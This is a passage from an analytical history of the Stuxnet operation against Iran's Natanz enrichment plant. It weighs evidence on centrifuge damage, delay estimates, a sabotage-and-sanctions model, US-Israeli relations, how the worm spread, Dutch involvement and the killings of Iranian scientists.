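The last row treats all the broken machines as coming from A26, but Iran was also removing some from another module. The true number could also be higher, since the 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges and Iran may have replaced others so quickly that the inspectors never noticed. But some of the thousand would have broken without Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of IR-1s could fail in a normal year. Losing more than 10 percent in six months is at least double that rate, which is a serious problem but far short of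 destroying the plant.

Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the failures, given their timing, how closely its frequencies fit the IR-1, and President Ahmadinejad's admission in November 2010 that enemy software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". This is not certain, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected, and the IAEA did not know which frequency converters Natanz used. Albright and colleagues considered whether A26 had instead received a batch of badly made centrifuges. They thought this would be unusual, since the first module had run fairly well, and it would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

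### What would count as a delay

The New York Times reported in 2011 that a confidential study circulating in American national laboratories put Iran's setback at one to two years. Langner estimated two years. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, say Stuxnet disrupted enrichment for less than a year. Barzashka (2013) dissents most strongly in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed.

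The skeptics' best evidence is that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was losing its centrifuges, and stayed at the higher level for many months. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

The damage to the centrifuges and the rise in output can both be real. In November 2009, six of module A26's cascades were enriching and 12 were not. Three months later, six were still enriching and Iran had disconnected 11 of the others. Most of the centrifuges it removed that winter had therefore probably not been producing anything for some time. If Stuxnet reduced the module's output, it did so earlier, between June and November, when the number of cascades enriching fell by half. Meanwhile, the plant was getting more from the machines that still worked, though far less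 than they were designed to produce. Iran also gave priority to keeping output steady. Ynet reported that a Western diplomat with access to the IAEA's confidential reports had told the Washington Post that the Iranians replaced broken machines quickly.

A rising stock does not rule out a delay. Suppose a plant would normally make 100 kilograms a month and sabotage holds it to 80. Its stock still grows every month, but takes 15 months instead of 12 to reach 1,200 kilograms, a delay of three months. Calculating that delay requires knowing how much the plant would have made without sabotage, and nobody knows that for Natanz. Albright and colleagues thought Iran had probably expected to make more than it did, but they could not say how much more.

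How much time Iran lost also depends on what is being measured. A draft report from Albright's institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The inspectors' figures fit this conclusion well. In August 2010, nine months after the trouble became obvious, six of A26's cascades were still out of service, and every replacement used up a centrifuge that could have gone into a new cascade.

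The public evidence supports the claim that Stuxnet set back growth in one part of the plant by most of a year, but not that it delayed a weapon by two years. Langner, whose estimate of the setback is among the longest, agrees that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce the output of enriched uranium, and thinks Iran was in no hurry to turn its stock into weapons material. If Iran had no date in mind for a bomb, sabotage could not push that date back, only lengthen the time Iran would have needed if it had decided to rush.

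Barzashka even argues that Stuxnet helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarizes her argument that the worm's discovery exposed weaknesses that might have stayed hidden, and that the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment both rose afterward. This claim has the same weakness as the official estimates, because Iran might have expanded just as fast, or faster, without the worm. Her stronger point, in a passage Datamation quotes, is that Iran kept increasing its potential to build a weapon "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". An ally that fears being left to face a nuclear Iran may agree to wait if it believes that sabotage has delayed the program by two years. If the delay is really nine months, and applies only to the plant's growth, the ally has agreed to wait too long.

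### Making a government doubt its engineers

Besides delaying a program, sabotage might succeed by improving the attacker's bargaining position or making the target more willing to accept limits. Vićić and colleagues use a mathematical model of what they call clandestine distortion to show how even unnoticed sabotage could do this. In their model, hidden sabotage makes a government underestimate its chances of success, while sanctions, which are public, show it what to give up.

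A government is pursuing a project whose true chance of success is *b*. It cannot observe *b* directly and has to judge from results, such as how often its centrifuges break. If nobody is interfering, the results reflect *b* accurately. If a rival is secretly tampering with them, they suggest a chance of only

*b* / (1 + γ)

where γ is the strength of the tampering. When γ is 1, a project with a 60 percent chance looks like one with a 30 percent chance. The tampering does no physical damage in the model, so any effect comes from the false impression. (fast16, which only changed numbers, fits that assumption better than Stuxnet does.)

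The rival threatens sanctions that will cost the government *S* if it continues its project, and success would be worth *V*. If sabotage were impossible, the government would give up whenever *b*, the chance of success, was below *S*/*V*. For example, if sanctions cost 40 percent of what success is worth, it would abandon any project with less than a 40 percent chance of success.

The government does not know whether its rival is capable of this kind of sabotage. Some rivals can do it cheaply and others would find it too expensive, and in the case that interests Vićić and colleagues, only the capable ones attack. Both kinds threaten sanctions, so the threat itself gives nothing away. If *p* is the probability that the rival is not capable, and the results suggest a chance of θ, the government's estimate of its true chance is

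*p*θ + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ)θ

This is an average of the results taken at face value and the results corrected for tampering. The formula applies when θ is low enough for tampering to be a possible explanation. The table shows what it implies when *S*/*V* is 40 percent and γ is 1.

| Government's belief that its rival is sabotaging it | Gives up below this true chance, if sabotage is happening | Gives up below this true chance, if it is not |
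|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 27% |
| 90% | 42% | 21% |
| Close to 100% | 40% | 20% |

Sabotage can lead a government that barely suspects it to abandon a project with a 70 percent chance of success. As the government grows more suspicious, it blames more of its failures on the enemy and corrects for them, until sabotage no longer affects its decision. Exposure adds to this suspicion by revealing what the attacker can do.

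The attacker cannot simply stop at that point, though, because a government that is sure it is being sabotaged will double the chance of success its results suggest. If the results are accurate, it becomes far too confident and will persist with a project that has a 25 percent chance of succeeding. The attacker therefore has to continue sabotage that gains it nothing, only to avoid encouraging its opponent. The right-hand column also shows that sanctions are less effective when the country imposing them is wrongly suspected of being able to sabotage.

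The formula probably exaggerates the effect. It gives tampering the same probability before and after the government sees its results, but poor results are a reason to suspect tampering. If every value of *b* is equally likely at first, correcting for this lowers the table's 53 percent to 48. Hidden sabotage still helps, but by about 8 percentage points instead of 13.

Vićić and colleagues think something like this happened in Iran. Reports described officials firing scientists and shutting down blocks of centrifuges while they looked for the cause of the failures. Iran also became more willing to negotiate in these years. It held secret talks with the Obama administration and, in 2015, accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief.

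The timing does not fit this explanation well. Analysts identified Stuxnet in 2010, but Iran made its main concessions between 2013 and 2015, when the model predicts that the effect should have faded. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had their own momentum by then, and they accept that nobody can know whether the talks would have started without Stuxnet. The production figures also count against the explanation. Iran's leaders may have heard about broken centrifuges, but they could also see that the plant was making more enriched uranium than before, which was unlikely to persuade them that their engineers would fail. They also had reason to doubt their engineers apart from any sabotage, because by Langner's count the engineers took more than ten years to reach a stage that Pakistan reached in two.

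There is somewhat better evidence about what happens after sabotage is exposed. After incidents at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, Iranian officials suspected sabotage almost at once. Vićić and colleagues also point to North Korea, where a missile failed seven of its first eight tests. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was responsible, and instead of firing his missile scientists, he held galas for them and built them apartment towers. Experts disagree about whether the United States had sabotaged the missiles. If it had not, Stuxnet's exposure had given Kim a reason to keep trusting engineers who were themselves responsible for the failures.

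## Stuxnet as an agreement between allies, its spread and its exposure

According to Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (New York Times, 2012), American officials built Stuxnet with Israel because they needed Israeli help to break the centrifuges at Natanz and wanted to keep Israel from bombing the plant. If so, Stuxnet was an attempt to offer a worried ally an alternative to war, though it is much less clear that Israel accepted it as one.

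### What each partner wanted

The program, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006, when President George W. Bush had few good options for dealing with Iran. European governments were divided over what sanctions would cost their economies, and Bush had little credibility on Iran's nuclear program after making false accusations about Iraq's weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged him to consider air strikes, but the administration repeatedly concluded that they would inflame a region already at war. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years without much effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the command responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing an attack on the computers that controlled the centrifuges. Bush was skeptical but approved it.

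A small program first spent months mapping the controllers at Natanz and sending the plans back to the NSA. The NSA then wrote the worm with Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit whose technical skills rivaled its own. Israel also had detailed intelligence about how Natanz operated. The Americans tested the worm on centrifuges of the same design, including some that Libya had handed over when it gave up its weapons program in 2003. Toward the end of Bush's term, officials spread the remains of one centrifuge across a conference table in the White House Situation Room.

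Israel would hold off from an air strike only if it believed that the sabotage was working, and several officials told Sanger that the only way to persuade the Israelis was to involve them deeply in every part of the program. An Israeli prime minister can't check an American assurance that Iran's centrifuges are failing, but can trust Israeli officers who see the results themselves. Involving Israel meant that Washington gave up sole control of the weapon. Sanger reports no Israeli promise to hold off, so if there was an agreement, it was loose.

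Obama inherited the program in January 2009 and gave his aides much the same reason for continuing it. He told them that if Olympic Games failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, because Israel might attack first and start a war that could spread through the region.

None of this has been officially confirmed. Sanger interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials over 18 months, and none agreed to be named. A Washington Post report, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012), also cited officials who attributed the worm to the two countries. At that time the American government had only recently admitted developing cyberweapons, and had never admitted using one. Israel has not publicly acknowledged Stuxnet either.

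Some of what the officials said fits poorly with other evidence. They told Sanger that new versions of the worm, released after its discovery in the summer of 2010, disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. But international inspectors had recorded the removal of about that many the previous winter. By February 2011, Symantec had collected 3,280 copies of the worm, none from a version newer than April 2010. The officials may have been describing later attacks that left no public trace, or may have confused two episodes.

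Their account of the motive has better support, some of it from named sources. Sobelman's *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the two countries' dealings over Iran, describes several Israeli moves that alarmed Washington in 2008. In May, Bush reportedly refused to give Prime Minister Ehud Olmert approval to attack Iran's nuclear sites. Israel also asked for new weapons that month, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates advised Bush to refuse them all because he thought supplying them would let a foreign government decide a matter of vital American interest. In June, more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise. The fighters flew 862 nautical miles, and Gates noted that Natanz was 860 from their airfield. Washington was therefore worried about an Israeli strike in the year the first attacks on the centrifuges began. According to Sobelman, this worry reportedly did much to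 persuade the United States to join the operation, and at times led it to take risks it might otherwise have avoided.

### Whether it restrained Israel

Netanyahu, who returned as Israel's prime minister in March 2009, coordinated his Iran policy with the United States through 2010. Daniel Shapiro, who became American ambassador in mid-2011, found the two countries' security establishments still working together, but this changed within three months.

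In October 2011, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta flew to Israel to ask for early warning of any attack on Iran, and the Israelis refused. Barak, the Israeli defense minister, later recalled refusing him even 24 hours' notice, although he did promise enough warning to protect American troops. That year, Israel's leaders ordered the military and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft entering Iran's airspace, and the United States sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. American agencies watched Israeli air bases, kept track of moonless nights and broke into the video feeds of Israeli drones and jets to find out whether Israel, their partner in the Natanz operation, was about to bomb Iran.

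Stuxnet did little to ease Barak's main worry. In November 2011, he warned that in less than a year Iran's program would enter a "zone of immunity", too dispersed and too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop it. One reason was a new enrichment plant near Fordow, which Obama had revealed in 2009. The United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" but that only the Americans could "deliver the knockout punch". If Israel let its chance pass, it would have to trust the United States to act, but Barak told Obama that "we can't be sure our friend will show up".

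This is the fear of abandonment, and breaking centrifuges at Natanz could not relieve it. Slower enrichment delays Iran's ability to build a bomb but does not keep the program within reach of Israeli aircraft.

Israel did not attack in those years, which Sobelman credits mainly to American pressure. Officials publicly doubted that an Israeli strike would do lasting damage, and General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not want to be "complicit" in one. Washington also sent senior officials to Israel every few weeks, reasoning that Israel wouldn't attack while the vice president was on his way. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, recalled that stopping the Israelis became in some ways a more immediate aim than stopping Iran. But the administration never threatened to abandon Israel or even to reassess the relationship. If such mild pressure was enough, Israel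 may not have been very determined to attack.

Sanctions gave Israel another reason to wait. It had been demanding measures against Iran's oil exports and central bank, which the Obama administration was holding back for fear of upsetting world markets. In December 2011, the Senate voted unanimously to impose them. The European Union added an oil embargo, and Iran's crude exports eventually fell by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed the sanctions anyway, but perhaps a year later. By that account, Israel's threats had sped up the sanctions, which gave it reason to keep making threats without carrying them out.

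Opposition inside Israel may have mattered just as much. In July 2012, an Israeli newspaper reported that the country's military and security chiefs unanimously opposed a strike, and President Shimon Peres soon said publicly that Israel could not do it alone. Barak himself had changed his mind by September, according to several accounts, and told a confidant of Obama's without informing Netanyahu. This opposition is hard to separate from American pressure, because Washington encouraged it. The newspaper's sources were American, and Obama had given Peres a medal at the White House in June.

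The threat may also have been a bluff. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, told Sobelman that he had doubts throughout, and that if it was a deception, at most two people knew. Barak said the preparations were "all real", but that Israel might still not have attacked. Another of his recollections makes a pure bluff less likely. He says a confidant of Netanyahu's sounded him out about attacking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would have felt obliged to support Israel or at least keep quiet.

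Sobelman does not include sabotage among the reasons for Israel's restraint in 2012. Stuxnet's defenders can reasonably claim at most that it helped keep Israel patient from 2008 to 2010. Even this is uncertain, because Olmert did not attack after Bush refused him in 2008, when the worm had barely begun operating. The war scare might have come earlier without Stuxnet, but nobody can test that.

Israel's threats, by contrast, had visible results. They sped up sanctions and the development of a bomb that could reach underground plants, and they drew tougher language from Obama. They also made Washington more eager for secret talks with Iran, which led to the 2015 nuclear deal that Netanyahu called a "historic mistake".

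### How the worm spread

Natanz was not connected to the internet, so someone had to carry the worm in. From 2009 the attackers relied on companies likely to have dealings with the plant to do this. Stuxnet copied itself through USB sticks, shared folders, a flaw in the Windows printing service and the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Each new copy carried a log of the name and network address of every computer in its chain of infection, including the one it had just infected.

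Symantec's researchers used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organizations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified the five as Iranian companies. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed its centrifuges.

| Version compiled | Companies infected first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2009 | Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda, Control-Gostar Jahed | Few known infections, though few copies survive |
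| March 1, 2010 | Behpajooh | 69% of the infections Symantec traced |
| April 14, 2010 | Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, probably Kalaye Electric | Much less spread than in March |

The 2009 version infected its first computer about 12 hours after the developers finished it. Kaspersky's researchers think this was too quick for anyone to have delivered it on a USB stick.

The worldwide outbreak began with the second attack on Behpajooh, in March 2010. A month later the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to one that almost certainly belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had connections to dozens of other businesses. By July, this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The security company VirusBlokAda had published the first report of the worm on June 17.

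By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. This was an undercount because it covered only machines that could contact the worm's control servers, and Iran seems to have blocked those connections in August. Kaspersky puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

Almost none of these infections caused physical damage, because Stuxnet attacked only equipment arranged like the centrifuge halls at Natanz. On other computers it looked for specific Siemens software and controllers, did not find the right combination, and kept copying itself. The owners still had to find and remove it, and at first none of them could know that it was harmless to them.

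### The quarrel over the code

In the summer of 2010, Panetta, then the CIA director, went with Cartwright and another official to tell Obama and Vice President Joe Biden that the worm had got out. According to Sanger's sources, the officials explained that an error in the code had let it onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it began to spread when the engineer left the plant and went online. "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis," one of them said, adding that they did not know whether Americans had been part of it. "They went too far," Biden said angrily. Obama asked whether to shut the program down, but decided to continue.

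The explanation about the engineer's computer is probably wrong. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that every infection began outside Natanz, as Grooten reported in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it* (2014). In principle, the worm could have entered the plant from a contractor and then escaped, but the chain of infections Kaspersky reconstructed, from Behpajooh to the steelmaker and then abroad, explains the outbreak without an escape.

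The officials were right that someone had modified the worm. The March 2010 version was the first to exploit a flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files, which let the worm run automatically from a USB stick. The 2009 version could also start itself from a USB stick, through Windows' autorun feature, but it had fewer ways of spreading. A new way of infecting computers looks more like a deliberate choice than a programming error. A plausible reason is that Stuxnet needed to spread to improve its chances of reaching an isolated controller, as the Institute for Science and International Security observed in a 2010 report (reprinted in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, D'Ascanio's 2015 teaching case for the Red Cross). Symantec's researchers also thought that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary. In Maschmeyer's terms, the attackers gave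 up some control over the weapon to improve its chances of reaching the target.

The new feature does not fully explain the outbreak. The April 2010 version was almost identical, yet it hardly spread even when the attackers released it at the same company. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that the March copy may have reached a department with looser security, or that the recovered copies may not be representative. Bad luck may have contributed to the outbreak as much as anyone's decision.

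None of this shows who made the change. The case against Israel consists of the officials' suspicion and a possible motive, since Israel was in more of a hurry and had more reason to risk exposure to get results. But Sanger writes that both countries had been targeting the same part of the plant and that it is unclear who introduced the error. The security companies that analyzed the code could not determine who was responsible.

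More troubling, the officials admitted that they did not know whether the United States had taken part in the change. Obama had been approving the program step by step, yet his advisers could not say who had agreed to the version that exposed it. Allies who build a weapon together can each be blamed for the other's decisions. Iran could not tell which ally was responsible, and Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran its nuclear agency, said in November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent the virus. Even if Israel made the change alone, the United States still risked retaliation for it.

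### What other attackers could learn

Once the worm was loose, anyone could study it. Symantec published a full analysis on September 30, 2010, little more than three months after the first public report. By then outsiders knew that the worm exploited four unpatched flaws in Windows and used certificates stolen from two technology companies to make Windows trust its drivers. It also contained the first known code for hiding changes inside an industrial controller.

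The Windows flaws were probably the part of Stuxnet least valuable to later attackers. Microsoft released its first repair in August, and two of the flaws were not secret before Stuxnet. Another malicious program had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had described the printing flaw in April 2009. The overall method was harder to patch, and later attackers could see how to enter through a contractor, change a controller's instructions and show the operators normal readings while the machinery broke.

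Obama repeatedly warned aides that if the United States acknowledged using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks. The United States was especially vulnerable to such attacks because no country's infrastructure depended more on computers. But the Siemens equipment that Stuxnet targeted also ran factories and power plants in many countries whose governments had no say in the operation. Iran announced its own military cyber unit in 2011.

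### The Dutch agent

The Netherlands helped Israel and the United States get Stuxnet into Natanz but, unlike them, apparently did not know what it was helping to deliver. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported this in two investigations, which the Dutch government has not confirmed.

NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes the first. In 2004, American and Israeli intelligence asked the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, to find a way into Natanz. The AIVD had been following the trafficker A. Q. Khan's network since the 1970s and had broken into the email of Iran's defense establishment in 2000. It set up two front companies with Iranian employees, references and a record of earlier jobs. The Iranians became suspicious of one, but the other got into the plant as a supplier of peripheral equipment. An Iranian engineer working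 for the AIVD visited several times and collected information that the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the worm. The engineer then installed it from a USB stick around September 2007. Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens controllers. Britain and France also helped, in ways that remain unknown.

In January 2024, after interviewing dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the newspaper changed its account of the saboteur from an Iranian engineer to a Dutch one. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), he was Erik van Sabben, whom the AIVD had recruited two years before the operation. He already travelled to Iran for work, and his Iranian wife had relatives there. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*,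 the worm was probably in a water pump that he installed, and it is unclear whether he knew. He later died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai, and the newspaper found no sign of foul play.

The change of saboteur and method is a reason to be careful with the details. The approximate date has some independent support, because the first known copy of the early worm surfaced in November 2007.

The Dutch services knew that they were helping to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, de Volkskrant reported, but not that their agent was bringing in a new kind of cyberweapon. "The Americans used us," one intelligence source said. Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende's cabinet reportedly knew nothing about the operation, and neither did the parliamentary committee that oversees secret intelligence work. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports only that it is unclear whether Balkenende himself knew.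 An AIVD executive suggested that the service may have deliberately kept the government in the dark because of the political consequences. The executive described this custom as keeping the prime minister's doorstep clean.

Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, doubts that the service acted alone. He argues that if its leaders knew about the operation, they almost certainly spoke to the responsible ministers, and if they didn't know, they had nothing to report. De Volkskrant, however, describes a service that knew about the sabotage but not the weapon. Such a service could still have told ministers about the sabotage.

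The official record does not settle the matter. According to its *Annual report 2024* (2025), the oversight Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services asked for a letter about the allegations, discussed it with two ministers on January 18, 2024, and saw no reason for further questions. The committee may have learned that ministers had known after all, or accepted some other explanation, but its members have to keep such things secret. A week later, in written answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), the interior minister declined to discuss any Dutch involvement. Asked whether the AIVD had committed an act of war, he replied that such judgments require a careful assessment of all the circumstances.

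Leiden University's *Government unaware of Dutch involvement in Iran nuclear weapons programme sabotage* (2024) quotes Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, as saying that the mission "could have put us in direct conflict with Iran". If de Volkskrant is right that the Dutch cabinet didn't know about the operation, the cabinet had no chance to refuse to join, ask its allies for protection or get its citizens out beforehand. Yet the evidence Iran was most likely to find was Dutch. Had guards at Natanz caught van Sabben, the trail would have led to the AIVD, and an honest denial from The Hague would have sounded like any other government's denial. His wife's relatives in Iran would also have been in danger. The Americans and Israelis could have kept denying responsibility while the Netherlands took the blame.

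Even a full report from the AIVD would not have let ministers judge the danger properly, because the service itself did not know what the weapon was. Sabotaging a plant with faulty parts was an old method, but Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called Stuxnet the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction. A cabinet might reasonably have accepted the use of faulty parts and refused such a cyberattack. Ministers who were not informed can truthfully tell parliament that they knew nothing, but their ignorance protects the country much less, since Iran had no reason to care which Dutch officials had been informed.

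The Dutch may have had a warning that such work could lead to war. In 2008, the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD had been infiltrating and sabotaging Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled an agent because the United States was supposedly about to attack, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008). It is unclear whether this was the Natanz operation, and the American attack did not come. Iranian officials could have read the story, which appeared almost two years before anyone found the worm. The only Iranian response the minister mentioned in 2024 was a list of questions that Tehran's foreign ministry sent after the first de Volkskrant investigation in 2019.

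## Killed scientists, false flags and Iran's reprisals, 2010–2014

While Stuxnet was still breaking centrifuges unnoticed, someone began killing the people who worked on Iran's nuclear program. Iran's leaders could mistake a cracked rotor for a faulty part, but they knew at once that a bomb on a car was an enemy attack, and they blamed both Israel and the United States. Over the next few years, attackers whom Western governments linked to Iran targeted Israeli diplomats, a Saudi oil company and dozens of American banks. If Washington's denials were true, some of those attacks punished Americans for killings in which their government had no part.

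### The killings and Washington's denial

In January 2010, a motorcycle rigged with explosives killed Masoud Ali Mohammadi, a physics professor at Tehran University, outside his home. Two coordinated attacks that November killed Majid Shahriari and badly injured Fereydoon Abbasi, who later headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Darioush Rezaeinejad was shot dead in July 2011. During the morning rush hour on January 11, 2012, two men on a motorcycle stuck a magnetic bomb to a Peugeot in Tehran. The bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a chemical engineer who supervised a department at Natanz, and his bodyguard.

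No government admitted to any of these attacks, though many reports named Israel as the organizer. Simon, an American naval officer, writes in *Israel's Efforts to Defeat Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) that Meir Dagan, then head of the Mossad, told an American diplomat in 2007 that Israel would use covert action to keep nuclear technology and knowledge from Iran. Killing scientists removes their knowledge from the program and may frighten their colleagues, but the killings did not stop the program. Simon wrote that Iran had mastered enrichment to 20 percent, and he thought Israel relied too heavily on covert operations.

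A State Department spokesperson called the idea of American involvement in the first killing "absurd". After the November attacks, another said only that the United States decried terrorism and had no information. In January 2012 the department at first declined to respond to Iran's accusations, according to the broadcaster VOA. The White House then said that the United States "had absolutely nothing to do" with the bomb, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton "categorically" denied that the United States had taken part in any violence inside Iran.

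Zenko, in *Iranian Scientists and U.S. Targeted Killings*, called these statements "atypically emphatic" because the government's usual policy was not to comment on targeted killings. The Obama administration had a reason to speak up that week. Chris Toensing, writing for the Middle East research group MERIP (2012), noted reports of back-channel efforts to restart nuclear talks. The day before the bombing, the administration had also pressed the Washington Post to correct an article suggesting that a top intelligence official wanted sanctions to bring down Iran's government.

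### Why the denial was hard to believe

Iran's Atomic Energy Organization blamed "the criminal Israeli regime and America" for the killing. Its ambassador to the United Nations wrote of "firm evidence" against "certain foreign quarters" but supplied none. Clinton's denial probably changed few minds in Tehran, because a guilty government would also have denied involvement.

Washington could have made its denial more convincing by naming Israel as the killer, or by publicly withholding help until the killings stopped. Either step would have damaged the partnership and signaled to Israel that American support was in doubt, while American officials were visiting every few weeks to urge patience. A country's main backer is suspected because of its support, so it can't easily prove its innocence without withdrawing some of that support.

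Zenko argued that the denial over Iran was less credible because the United States refused to discuss its own targeted killings. By his count, it had carried out more than 300 such operations outside Iraq and Afghanistan in about ten years, mostly by drone.

Clinton's denial covered violence but not sabotage. Five months later the New York Times reported that the United States had spent years attacking the machinery at Natanz, where Ahmadi Roshan had worked. An Iranian official could have believed her denial and still concluded that the United States was helping to break the centrifuges while Israel killed the engineers, as part of a shared plan.

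Zenko thought it "highly doubtful" that Obama had authorized the killing of civilian scientists, and unlikely that American agencies had permission to share intelligence for that purpose. If he was right, Clinton was telling the truth, though Iran still had understandable reasons not to believe her.

### The false-flag report

Two days after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Perry (2012) reported in *Foreign Policy* that Mossad officers had posed as CIA officers, carrying American passports and plenty of dollars, to recruit members of Jundallah. Some of the meetings took place in London. Jundallah was a militant group from Iran's Baluch minority, who are mostly Sunni in a Shiite state. It had killed officials, women and children.

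The story came from memos written in the last years of the Bush administration, which rejected reports from 2007 and 2008 that the CIA was backing Jundallah. According to Perry's sources, the memos showed that Washington had barred even incidental contact with the group while the Mossad was recruiting from it. One intelligence officer told Perry that President Bush "went absolutely ballistic" when he heard this. The White House feared that Israel was putting Americans at risk of reprisals and endangering US relations with Pakistan, which Iran was pressing to crack down on Jundallah. According to a summary by JMCC, a Palestinian media center, Obama later downgraded joint intelligence programs with Israel. If he did, the cut was selective, because work on Stuxnet continued.

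A senior Israeli official called the report "absolute nonsense". Israel usually says nothing about the Mossad, but The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report* explains that officials feared a return to the distrust of the 1980s, when the Americans caught Jonathan Pollard spying for Israel. According to emptywheel's *The False Flag Waves in the Fog*, the official's proof was that Dagan, who ran the Mossad at the time, was still welcome in Washington. This is weak proof, because the Bush administration needed Israel's help at Natanz and had a good reason to keep receiving Dagan however angry it was.

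Perry's evidence is limited. Two serving officials described the memos, but only one had read them. Four retired officers confirmed that the operation took place. All six were anonymous Americans, and Toensing points out that many people at the Pentagon and the CIA disliked their Israeli counterparts. Neither the CIA nor the White House answered Perry's questions before the article appeared. Perry also found no evidence linking Jundallah to the killings of the scientists.

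In *Getting Close to Terror, but Not to Stop It*, Risen and Apuzzo (2014) found that American intelligence had received a warning before a Jundallah car bomb killed 11 Revolutionary Guards in 2007. According to the Daily Beast's (2014) summary of their findings, a police officer from the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had been dealing with a Jundallah informant who had been on the FBI's payroll since 1996, and the aim was to gather information, not to stop attacks. This doesn't mean that the United States supported the group, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on even incidental contact. It also means that some Jundallah members who thought they were dealing with Americans may have been right.

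### Three kinds of misplaced blame

Clinton faced Iranian officials who held the United States responsible for what its partner did. Perry's story, true or not, describes a different problem, in which an impersonator gives such officials evidence against the United States. A country can also be blamed because an investigator makes an ordinary mistake, and the three problems need different remedies.

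**Honest error** is a mistake about the facts. When a bomb went off in Istanbul in May 2011, the Turkish authorities first suspected Kurdish militants. Within weeks, better evidence led investigators to conclude that Hezbollah and Iranian agents had been trying to kill the Israeli consul general.

In **blame by association**, the accuser may correctly identify who planted the bomb but also blame the bomber's powerful ally, assuming that the weaker state couldn't act, or wouldn't dare to, without it. More evidence about the bomber doesn't change this. Only visible distance between the partners might, and Washington showed little. In Toensing's view, Israelis could pass for Americans in Iran mainly because Washington's hostility was so well established.

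Impersonation creates evidence against the wrong state. A captured recruit might sincerely tell interrogators that the CIA had hired him. Iran Times' *Israelis posed as CIA agents* suggested that this may have convinced Iran that Washington backed Jundallah, whatever the Americans said. The United States would have had to expose its partner, Israel, to clear itself.

*Foreign Policy's "False Flag"*, by emptywheel, notes that Perry never made clear whom the Israelis were trying to fool. They may only have wanted to recruit people who would refuse to work for Israel, in which case Iran's anger at the United States was a side effect. Toensing raised the suspicion that Israel was killing the scientists partly to trap the United States in an escalating conflict with Iran. Perry's article is not evidence of such a plan. But whether the Israelis had meant to redirect the blame would make little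 difference to an American diplomat within reach of Iranian agents.

A guilty party can also deflect blame by alleging a false flag. When bombs hit Israeli diplomats a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Iran said Israel had planted them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran accuses Israel of setting up attacks on its own diplomats*.

### Bombs in Delhi, Tbilisi and Bangkok

On February 13, 2012, a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car that was taking the defense attaché's wife to collect her children from school. The explosion injured her, her driver and a few bystanders. About three hours later, someone found a similar bomb on a local embassy employee's car in Tbilisi, Georgia, and the police defused it. The next day, explosives went off accidentally in a house that a group of Iranians had rented in Bangkok. One of them, already injured,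 threw a bomb at a taxi that would not stop for him, hurting the driver and four others. He then tried to throw another at the police, and it blew off his legs. Thai police concluded that the group had planned to attack Israeli diplomats.

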